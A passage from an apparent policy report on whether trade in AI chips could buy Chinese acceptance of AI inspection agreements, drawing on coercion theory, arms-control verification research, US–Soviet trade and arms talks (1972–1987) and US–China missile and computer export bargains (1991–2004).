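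Well-known sanctions may also make economic pressure look less effective than it is, because a target that is going to yield has every reason to do so before the sanctions begin. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion therefore ends with a threat, and finds support for this in data on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals. This offers little reassurance about chips, because Washington has blocked sales of the best ones to China since 2022 and Beijing has already absorbed much of the harm that Washington could have threatened. To win a concession with those chips now, Washington would mostly have to promise to sell them, and Beijing would have to believe the promise.

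### How leverage wears out

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of economic networks for coercion "weaponized interdependence." In a 2019 article, they pointed out that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a chokepoint to cut others off, or watch what passes through it. The United States has done both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

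Foreign suppliers' sales records can replace some of the inspection an AI agreement would need, because they give Washington a rough count of China's chips that Beijing doesn't control. The records don't cover chips China makes itself, so if Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, Washington loses both that count and the ability to threaten to cut off supply.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model how targets respond to this kind of power. A dominant state can make another accept only demands that harm it less than losing access would. This is the acceptance rule with s = q = 0 and p = 1, which reduces to t > c. Other governments anticipate this pressure and reduce what they would lose by refusing, either by subsidising domestic alternatives or by restricting their companies' use of the dominant state's products.

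In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every other country cuts itself off from the dominant state completely. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. This outcome is deliberately extreme, but China's efforts to replace Nvidia fit the model's logic.

A dominant state that loses a little control over supply can lose much of its power. Clayton and colleagues compare a state that controls 95 per cent of the supply of an input with one that controls 85 per cent. In the second case, three times as much supply is outside the state's control (15 per cent rather than 5), which may be enough for a medium-sized country to manage without that state. The calculation applies only loosely to chips, because China is a very large buyer and its own chips are imperfect substitutes for Nvidia's. Still, the first few percentage points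 of market share that Chinese producers gain could weaken American leverage disproportionately.

The dominant state can keep other countries dependent for longer by limiting its use of coercion, because countries that trust the limit have less reason to build alternatives. This suggests that Washington would keep more leverage if it credibly reserved the threat of a chip cut-off for a few important demands. Using chips to press for concessions on tariffs, soybeans and AI safety all at once would probably speed up the search for substitutes.

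Washington's success also depends on whether it presses Chinese companies or their government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that companies can be easier to coerce than their governments, because each company considers only its own costs. Suppose Nvidia offered chips to Chinese AI companies on condition that they accept audits. Each company that accepted would leave fewer engineers writing software for Huawei's chips, which would make those chips less useful to the companies still using them. A single company has little reason to care about this effect, but Beijing does care, so it might forbid audits that the companies would accept.

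Pressing the Chinese government lets Washington threaten losses in one industry to get a concession in another, so its threats can involve access to finance or consumer markets as well as chips. In any case, Beijing would have to consent to an inspection agreement between the two states.

William Norris, who studies economic statecraft, offers a more practical test of leverage. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, summarises three conditions from Norris's work:

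- The state applying pressure needs the trade less than its target does.
- The target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price.
- The demand is small enough for the target to grant.

Only the last of these conditions concerns c. The essay argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of them. Intel, Qualcomm and other chip companies earned more in China than in the United States, manufacturers moved their sourcing to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, and Beijing could not accept permanent American dominance of advanced technology. The argument is convincing for tariffs but weaker for the most advanced AI chips, because no other foreign seller can easily replace Nvidia. Even with those chips, the size of the demand matters, because China could tolerate a request for agreed tests of a few dangerous capabilities much more easily than a request to open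 its laboratories.

### What inspectors learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the security risk created by what inspectors learn. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking or by building up its own forces. Sometimes even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much, and no deal is possible. In their model, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

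Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear that inspections threatened his safety, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

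Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little it had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

These cases expose a weakness in the acceptance rule, which assumes that enough trade can offset c. No amount of oil revenue would have compensated Saddam for a successful coup. The inspecting state might also learn something so useful that it would rather exploit the information than keep paying for access. In that situation, trade can help only if the inspecting state would lose enough of it by breaking the deal.

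Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting each side inspect the other's missile sites at any time, then realised that it could not accept this for its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more selective. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights, lets the observed country check the other side's aircraft or supply its own, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust that inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies.

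### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why c is higher for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

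The paper examines 24 weapons technologies and divides some of them into periods, which gives 29 episodes. The table groups the episodes by the two variables.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | 2 episodes, both with agreements (such as long-range rockets since 1970) | 16 episodes, all with agreements, most of them with limited inspections or none (such as warships and aircraft) |
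| Hard to tell military from civilian | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology) | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement, which has no verification (biological technology since 1953) |

Nuclear technology shows why an inspection agreement is possible even when a technology has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

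During the 1970s, armed forces and businesses came to use satellites for many purposes. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites.

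Vaynman and Volpe coded 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, and five as neither supporting nor contradicting it. That is an impressive record, but they were judging their own theory, and some cases allow other readings. For example, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space launchers. If satellites made the difference, better monitoring might also make agreement on AI possible. The prospects for AI are worse if the changes in the missiles made the difference, because military AI shows little sign of becoming visibly different from civilian AI.

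### Applying the two variables to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable difficulties. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that access could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. The American and Chinese promise of November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control is an agreement of this kind. But other states can respond to a violation of such a limit only after it has done its damage.

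Their data do not settle the matter for AI chips, because they left out components such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would also belong in the lower right, and that states have never agreed to limit them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about whether inspection would have worked.

Where AI belongs also depends on what an agreement would limit. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to separate military systems from civilian ones, but a cap on the size of all training runs would not. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers between the world wars could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones but far too costly for their economies. A cap on training runs would also sacrifice commercial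 value to make verification easier, but governments might find it more tolerable than a ban on motor vehicles because smaller and existing models could stay in use.

The choice of site also matters. Coe and Vaynman argue that states can verify a ban on making nuclear material more safely than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the material comes from a few large plants while weapons work can take place at many military bases. The largest data centres are also few and hard to hide, and counting the chips inside them would reveal much less than examining the models that run on them. The comparison with nuclear plants is imperfect, though, because one data centre may serve hundreds of companies and perhaps the armed forces too.

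Rivals can also work to reduce c before they negotiate any limits. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification methods one of the more suitable subjects for joint work between rivals. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. With better methods, a weaker promise of trade could be enough to persuade a state to accept inspection. In the example at the start, the state refused when it saw only a 50 per cent chance of keeping the trade by accepting, because the expected value of the trade was 30 and c was 40. If better methods reduced c to 25, it would accept on the same terms.

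## US–Soviet trade and arms control, 1972–1987

In the early 1970s the US government tried to use trade to make the Soviet Union a more restrained rival. The trade agreement it negotiated collapsed before taking effect, but talks on nuclear missiles continued. In 1987, when it had very little American trade to lose, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of a kind it had refused for decades.

### Trade as a reward for restraint

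Richard Nixon became president in 1969 believing that the disputes between the superpowers were connected. He wrote that real cooperation in one place could not last long during a crisis in another (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser and later secretary of state, applied the idea to trade. *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (Yungblyud and Ilyin, 2023) quotes Kissinger's memoirs on withholding trade concessions when Soviet conduct was "adventurous" and granting them "in measured doses" when it was cooperative. This loose form of issue linkage tied no tariff cut to any particular Soviet act, so Moscow could not be sure what would earn a concession.

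American leverage over the Soviet Union was modest from the start. In 1971 the United States sold the Soviet Union goods worth $162 million, less than 4 per cent of what all non-communist countries sold it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974). The Soviet Union could buy most machinery in Western Europe or Japan. After a run of bad harvests, it wanted American grain, along with US government-backed credit for large projects.

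In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) accords, which limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. A grain deal followed in July and a general trade agreement in October.

Under the trade agreement, the United States would grant Soviet goods most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the ordinary tariffs it charged most of its trading partners. This would have cut the American price of Soviet vodka from about $8.50 to $6.50. In return, Moscow agreed to pay at least $722 million by 2001 for American aid from the Second World War, but it owed only $48 million of that unless Congress approved the lower tariffs. The two sides had therefore protected themselves against the problem Drezner describes, in which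 one party collects its benefit and then breaks the deal.

Trade grew quickly without the agreement. American exports to the Soviet Union reached $1.19 billion in 1973, mostly because of grain, and two-way trade that year nearly matched the agreement's three-year target. This growth created opposition in the United States. Soviet buyers had quietly bought a quarter of the 1972 American wheat crop, reportedly at about $1.63 a bushel, and by January 1974 the price had risen to $5.69.

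It is hard to show that trade led to the missile limits. Kissinger later told senators that Washington had opened commercial talks only after Moscow began to show restraint, which fits the plan. But both governments had military reasons to want SALT I, and satellites made it easy to verify.

### Congress changes the terms

Lower tariffs needed a vote in Congress, where Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted freer emigration from the Soviet Union in return. The Soviet Union restricted the emigration of its Jewish citizens and in 1972 began charging educated emigrants a heavy tax. The Jackson–Vanik amendment withheld ordinary tariffs and US government credit from any communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax to leave. The House of Representatives passed it in December 1973 as part of a larger trade bill. Nixon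 considered a veto, but aides warned that losing the bill could wreck trade negotiations with other countries, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records.

Kissinger preferred to raise emigration privately. In testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974), he credited quiet requests with part of the rise in emigration from 400 people in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973, and with the suspension of the tax. He also sought a compromise. Soviet leaders told him they would let everyone leave except people with security clearances, and would not harass applicants. They gave no number and refused to call this an agreement, because they regarded emigration as a domestic matter. On 18 October 1974, Kissinger put these assurances in a letter to Jackson, who published it with a reply that named 60,000 emigrants a year as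 a benchmark.

Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter denying that any understanding existed. Kissinger kept the letter private, but the Soviet press agency published it. He learned of this on 18 December while at breakfast with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, according to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1975). Congress passed the trade bill anyway. The president could waive the Jackson–Vanik restrictions, but at first for only 18 months, although the 1972 agreement was meant to run for three years.

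Congress also reduced the reward by limiting Soviet credit from the Export-Import Bank, the government agency that finances American exports, to $300 million over four years. Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed the ceiling because he was angry that Moscow had cheered the Arab oil embargo of 1973. No more than $40 million of the credit could support fossil fuel projects, according to a later White House statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project. The bank had approved $248.5 million for the Soviet Union in the sixteen months to February 1974, so the ceiling would have cut the pace of lending by more than half. Moscow had hoped for about $8 billion, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S*, or up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Even the lower figure is more than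 26 times the ceiling.

In January 1975 the Soviet government refused to put the trade agreement into force. It objected that the new law broke the promise of unconditional tariff treatment and interfered in Soviet domestic affairs.

Americans disagreed about the cause. JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* quotes Jackson as saying that emigration "doesn't loom that large compared with credits". Jackson had an obvious interest in blaming the credit limits, which came from someone else's amendment. Kissinger blamed public statements that Moscow found hard to accept, but also called the credit ceiling an important factor. At a news conference printed in the *Department of State Bulletin* (1975), he suggested that Soviet leaders had weighed their total gain from the trade against the intrusion and "drew the balance sheet".

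This follows the acceptance rule, with a promise on emigration in place of inspection. Jackson's public claims raised c, what Moscow would lose by accepting, because Brezhnev would now be seen to yield. The short waiver lowered p, the chance that trade would continue if Moscow complied. The credit ceiling cut t, the value of the trade. Because all three changes made acceptance less attractive within a few months, the case can't show which was decisive. Gromyko's letter is the best evidence that publicity mattered independently, because it came before Congress gave final approval to the ceiling. But Moscow still let the assurances stand in private, and it rejected the trade terms only after it knew how small the reward would be.

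Public demands about a rival's domestic affairs can therefore help destroy a trade bargain, even when the rival has been quietly making concessions on the same subject. An American offer to trade chips for access to Chinese AI laboratories would run a similar risk if Congress wrote the terms into law and a senator announced them as a victory.

The emigration figures do not fit either side's argument neatly. For years up to 1982, the table adds together the emigrants to Israel and the United States listed in Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The 1986 figure comes from JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*, and the 1987 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Jewish 1987 Emigration Totals 8,011, Largest Since 1981*.

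| Year | Jewish emigrants | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Arms talks under way |
| 1973 | 34,800 | House passes Jackson–Vanik in December |
| 1974 | 20,600 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1979 | 51,400 | SALT II signed in June, Afghanistan invaded in December |
| 1982 | 2,700 | American sanctions over Poland |
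| 1986 | 914 | Reykjavik summit ends without agreement |
| 1987 | 8,011 | Missile treaty signed |

Emigration from the Soviet Union fell by about 40 per cent in 1974, before the Jackson–Vanik amendment became law. Kissinger did not know whether fewer people had applied or Moscow was reacting to Washington's failure to lower tariffs as promised. Defenders of the amendment can point to 1979, when a record number left while the law was in force. But the figures for the whole period better fit the simpler explanation that Moscow let more people leave when it wanted good overall relations with Washington.

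### Missile talks after the trade deal failed

In November 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a second missile treaty, with equal ceilings for both sides. The *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) provides for negotiations to resume in Geneva in January 1975. Moscow rejected the trade terms that month, but the talks went ahead. Kissinger told reporters that nothing in the Soviet messages suggested a change of political course. Ford and Brezhnev met again that summer in Helsinki.

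The SALT II treaty was not signed until June 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances of ratification in the Senate, although both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years. Losing the trade deal may have worsened relations, but the arms talks served a separate purpose and continued for more than four years after the deal fell through.

One exchange at Kissinger's news conference bears on Drezner's argument that rivals resist concessions for fear of inviting more demands. A reporter said that some in Congress had concluded from the trade bill that toughness had worked on emigration, so Washington should reopen the Vladivostok agreement and press for lower arms ceilings. Soviet leaders could hear this too, and it gave them a reason unrelated to emigration to reject the emigration terms.

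### CoCom and the technology that Washington would not sell

Throughout these years the United States and its allies also restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom met in Paris, was not based on a treaty, and kept lists of goods with military uses that members agreed not to sell to the bloc.

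*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) gives a mostly discouraging account of how CoCom, the Western export-control body, worked. By the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence had about a thousand agents stealing foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated, partly from documents supplied by a Soviet insider, that such efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. Member governments also weakened the controls by requesting exceptions, thousands of them each year during the détente of the 1970s. In the best-known breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment.

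The list of controlled exports also tended to grow, because almost any advanced industry can help an army, presidents used controls to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress criticized officials who allowed exports. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

European allies resented American pressure to restrict their trade with the Soviet Union. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts.

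CoCom may still have limited Soviet military power. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson's judgement that it was "probably" an important constraint. They think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology mattered more, and they do not see that weakness in China, the target of the present chip controls.

As with chips today, Washington could not threaten to cut off technology it already withheld, and Moscow had less need to buy technology it could get despite CoCom's export controls. Washington could still have offered to relax the controls, and some State Department officials wanted to do so to encourage arms control. But trading away a control that protected a military lead would have given up that protection, and the other members refused to let CoCom become a political instrument.

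### Inspectors without much trade

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty also allowed the sort of inspections that Soviet governments had long dismissed as licensed spying. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. For 13 years American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

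Trade can hardly explain the 1987 INF Treaty. That year the United States sold the Soviet Union about $1.5 billion of goods, much of them farm products, and bought about $0.4 billion in return. Together, this was roughly 0.3 per cent of American trade with the world and, after inflation, only about half the 1973 level. No president waived the Jackson–Vanik trade restrictions for the Soviet Union until December 1990. The Toshiba scandal also broke in 1987, so American politicians were demanding tighter technology controls while negotiators settled the treaty's inspection rules.

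The military explanation for the INF Treaty is strong. From late 1983, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union got them removed by giving up the missiles that had provoked their deployment. The treaty also banned the whole class of missile, so inspectors had less to check.

Economic strain is the other usual explanation. Soviet growth had stalled, oil prices roughly halved in 1986, and the CIA put military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of national product. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that this decline pushed Moscow towards retreat, and that Soviet isolation from international production made the decline worse. Strain gave Gorbachev a reason to ease the rivalry, but it does not explain very well why he accepted inspection. The banned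 missiles were a small part of the military budget, and earlier Soviet leaders had faced a slowing economy without letting foreigners into missile factories. Gorbachev's own views, and those of the scientists and reformers he listened to, probably account for much of the difference. He had already accepted compulsory inspections of military exercises in September 1986.

Copeland offers the most serious challenge to reading 1987 as a case without interdependence. In a 1999 article, he argued that Soviet hopes of future Western trade helped bring about both détente and the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev did want Western credit and technology, and he may have expected better relations to bring them. But this was not a bargain, because Washington made no trade concession conditional on the INF inspections, and Moscow accepted them more than three years before it could count on any such concession.

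A government can therefore accept very intrusive inspection without depending on trade with its rival, if it gains enough security from the agreement. The Pershing II missiles posed a specific danger to Moscow that only an agreement would remove. Beijing would need to see some American AI system, or the race to build it, as a similar danger before it opened its data centres for security reasons alone.

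## Computers and satellite launches for Chinese export restraint, 1991–2004

From 1991 the US government used trade to press China to stop its companies from exporting ballistic missiles, and later also to allow checks on where American computers in China had ended up. These demands were more specific than the general restraint Nixon and Kissinger had wanted from Moscow. The US could offer high-performance computers, which were useful to Chinese universities and telephone companies, and also to weapons designers. It could also offer permission to launch American-made satellites on Chinese rockets, which mattered to China's aerospace companies, which had few other customers for launches.

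The United States first offered launch permits to replace China's income from missile sales. In 1988 US officials discovered that China had sold Saudi Arabia some 30 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres, reportedly for close to $3 billion. That September the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington was ready to license satellites for launch in China. Deng gave a vague assurance of restraint. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, writes that Washington hoped launch fees would reduce the incentive to sell missiles. But a launch earned only $15 million to $30 million, so matching the Saudi deal would have taken at least a hundred launches. The fees also went to aerospace companies, not to the army-run trading company that had made the Saudi sale.

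After the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, the United States barred satellite exports to China unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. Each waiver was a small reward that presidents could grant or withhold. They issued 13 waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, between 1989 and 1998, according to *China* (Kan, 2003), a chronology prepared for the US Congress.

### The missile bargains

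Washington wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that several Western countries and Japan had announced in 1987. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to restrict the parts and technology for making them. China had no part in writing these rules, and its officials thought them unfair because they did not cover the strike aircraft that the United States exported in large numbers.

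By 1991 Chinese companies were marketing two missiles they had developed for export. Syria had signed a preliminary contract for the M-9, which had a range of 600 kilometres. Pakistan wanted the M-11, which Chinese brochures listed with a range of 290 kilometres when carrying an 800-kilogram load. That was just under the MTCR's distance limit, but the missile would fly further with a lighter load.

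In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on China over M-11 missile technology sent to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked export licences for satellites and fast computers, including 20 pending computer sales worth $30 million. Washington offered to lift them if China would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In November Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to follow the MTCR guidelines and would apply them to both the M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng in person for a written pledge. It arrived in February 1992, and the sanctions ended the next month. China cancelled its missile contract with Syria. Baker admitted years later that the pledge probably did not cover the M-11.

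In September 1992 Bush, who was behind in the polls, agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Two months later China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation. Beijing denied sending any missiles.

The Clinton administration imposed similar sanctions in August 1993, but only for sales of missile components. The State Department judged the evidence that China had sold complete missiles too weak, but the CIA disagreed. Such a finding would have required much harsher penalties, so the dispute over evidence also spared Washington a damaging decision. China replied that it had made its MTCR pledge in return for the end of the earlier sanctions, and would now reconsider it. Obtaining a promise by easing pressure has this weakness, because the other side can treat the promise as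 void when the pressure returns.

The United States soon tried rewards. In December 1993 Clinton approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions. China agreed to resume talks, but the talks made little progress until June 1994, when Clinton stopped making ordinary tariffs for Chinese goods conditional on human rights. That October China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, regardless of their advertised specifications. The promise settled the dispute over the M-11, and the United States lifted the sanctions in November.

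China seems to have kept the 1994 promise as written. Its companies stopped exporting complete missiles of the class it covered and sold parts, machine tools and training instead. They also helped Pakistan build a factory for its own version of the M-11, which was arguably worse than selling it more missiles. In 1995 Chinese officials said their pledge had never covered the MTCR's annex, the list of controlled equipment and technology.

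To close this gap, American officials drafted a larger offer in March 1998. The United States would support China's membership of the MTCR, raise the quota of satellite launches, and issue a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen restrictions for all future commercial launches. China would adopt full export controls and stop helping missile programmes in specified countries. Beijing rejected the offer in April, but in June, during Clinton's visit, it promised to prevent exports of equipment or technology that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable missiles. In exchange, Medeiros writes, Clinton said publicly in China that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. By the end of the year Chinese companies were increasing their help to Pakistan, which had a new reason to want it after India's nuclear tests in May.

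The next bargain, in November 2000, was the most explicit. China said it had no intention of helping any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a list of controlled missile exports. The United States waived the sanctions its law required for past Chinese sales to Pakistan and Iran, and agreed to resume processing satellite licences. Within a year, American officials concluded that a Chinese company had sent missile parts to Pakistan. China argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000, an exemption it had not announced at the time.

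In September 2001 the State Department sanctioned China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for two years. US law defined the target so broadly that the sanctions blocked satellite exports to the whole Chinese aerospace industry. The dispute was still open when the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice's complaint that China had issued no missile export controls and still insisted on exempting older contracts.

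China finally published the regulations in August 2002, requiring its companies to get a licence to export listed missile items. This was a real change because earlier controls had been internal rules that outsiders could not read. The dispute about enforcement continued. The George W. Bush administration had imposed ten rounds of sanctions over Chinese weapons-related exports by April 2004, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2004).

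None of these promises provided for inspections. The United States relied on intelligence to learn what had crossed the border into Pakistan. It did not publicly confirm that China had supplied complete M-11 missiles until September 1999, almost seven years after the delivery.

### Checking where the computers went

American officials wanted to inspect exported computers because they had made it much easier for foreign buyers to get them. In 1996 the Clinton administration divided the world into tiers and let companies ship medium-powered machines to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India without a licence. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. The following year it emerged that several computers had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress then required the Commerce Department to check every computer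 above a certain speed that American companies exported to those countries after 18 November 1997.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, the inspectors recorded the computer's serial number and whether anyone had upgraded it, asked who could use it remotely, and noted whether security at the site looked too strict for an ordinary business. These checks could show that a computer was in the right building, but not what it had been calculating.

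China had refused such visits, and a recent search had made it more suspicious of American inspectors. In 1993 the CIA believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it until China agreed to a joint search in a Saudi port. The search found nothing, and the United States did not apologise. Medeiros says that Chinese officials who had privately trusted the American information felt betrayed.

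In June 1998, the month of Clinton's trip to China, the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry signed a memorandum that allowed American officials to visit some exported computers. They could request a visit only if the computer had been sold after the agreement and the ministry had certified the buyer. The agreement therefore excluded the computers that had originally caused alarm.

In the law's first year, American companies exported 390 computers that it covered. Inspectors had checked 104 of them, and 187 of the 286 unchecked computers were in China. The Commerce Department sent inspection teams to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India in the 1998 fiscal year, but not to China. It told GAO that asking to see the excluded Chinese machines would be futile.

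China lost little by refusing visits, because the sales continued. Under the new law, companies had to notify the government of planned exports, and officials let 828 of 938 go ahead without a licence. They objected to dozens of sales to China, mostly because the buyers might have links to the military. In the acceptance rule, q was high, meaning China could expect to keep most of the computer trade whether or not it admitted inspectors.

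The later record of checks is not much better. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002 the Commerce Department approved 7,680 export licences for sensitive goods to countries of concern and made 428 checks, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). Of those licences, 2,644 were for China. The checks were spread over eight countries, but even if all of them had taken place in China, they would have covered fewer than one in six Chinese licences. GAO singled out China for limiting access.

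The visits that did take place were often superficial. Three-quarters of the officials who responded to a GAO survey said they lacked training in key technologies. Only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to obey.

The two governments reached a further understanding on visits in 2004, but it is classified, and even American agencies have disagreed about how far it goes. The Commerce Department later allowed selected Chinese companies to receive controlled goods without individual licences, and GAO objected that China had not agreed to on-site reviews of those companies. The department replied that it could use the 2004 agreement, according to eWeek, a technology magazine.

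Progress in computing also weakened this source of leverage. Computers that needed a licence one year were ordinary office equipment a few years later, and buyers could link cheap processors together to get similar performance. In July 1999 the United States raised by three-quarters the speed above which civilian buyers needed a licence. For the same reason, location checks on any one generation of AI chips may not stay useful for long.

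Still, China let American officials inspect equipment on its territory as part of a trading relationship, which it had previously refused to do. But the inspections required it to reveal very little.

### How the satellite reward lost its value

Giving China satellite launch business as an incentive to limit missiles had a drawback, because its Long March rockets and intercontinental missiles came from the same designs, and some of the same organisations made both. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology used in space rockets and long-range missiles and found that six were the same in both, four were similar, and only one, warheads, was unique to missiles.

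In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by Loral, an American company. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review by several companies, including its competitor Hughes. The companies allegedly gave the findings to China without US government approval. Loral said it had not told the Chinese how to fix anything, but it later agreed to a $20 million settlement. Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million over Hughes's conduct after this launch failure and an earlier one. By the end of 2002, China had completed 27 successful launches in a row, and critics suspected that American advice had helped.

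It is uncertain how much American technology helped Chinese missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any transfers had improved them "only incrementally". He may well be right, but the political damage was much larger. The *New York Times* reported the criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes in April 1998, two months after Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to Clinton's party in 1996.

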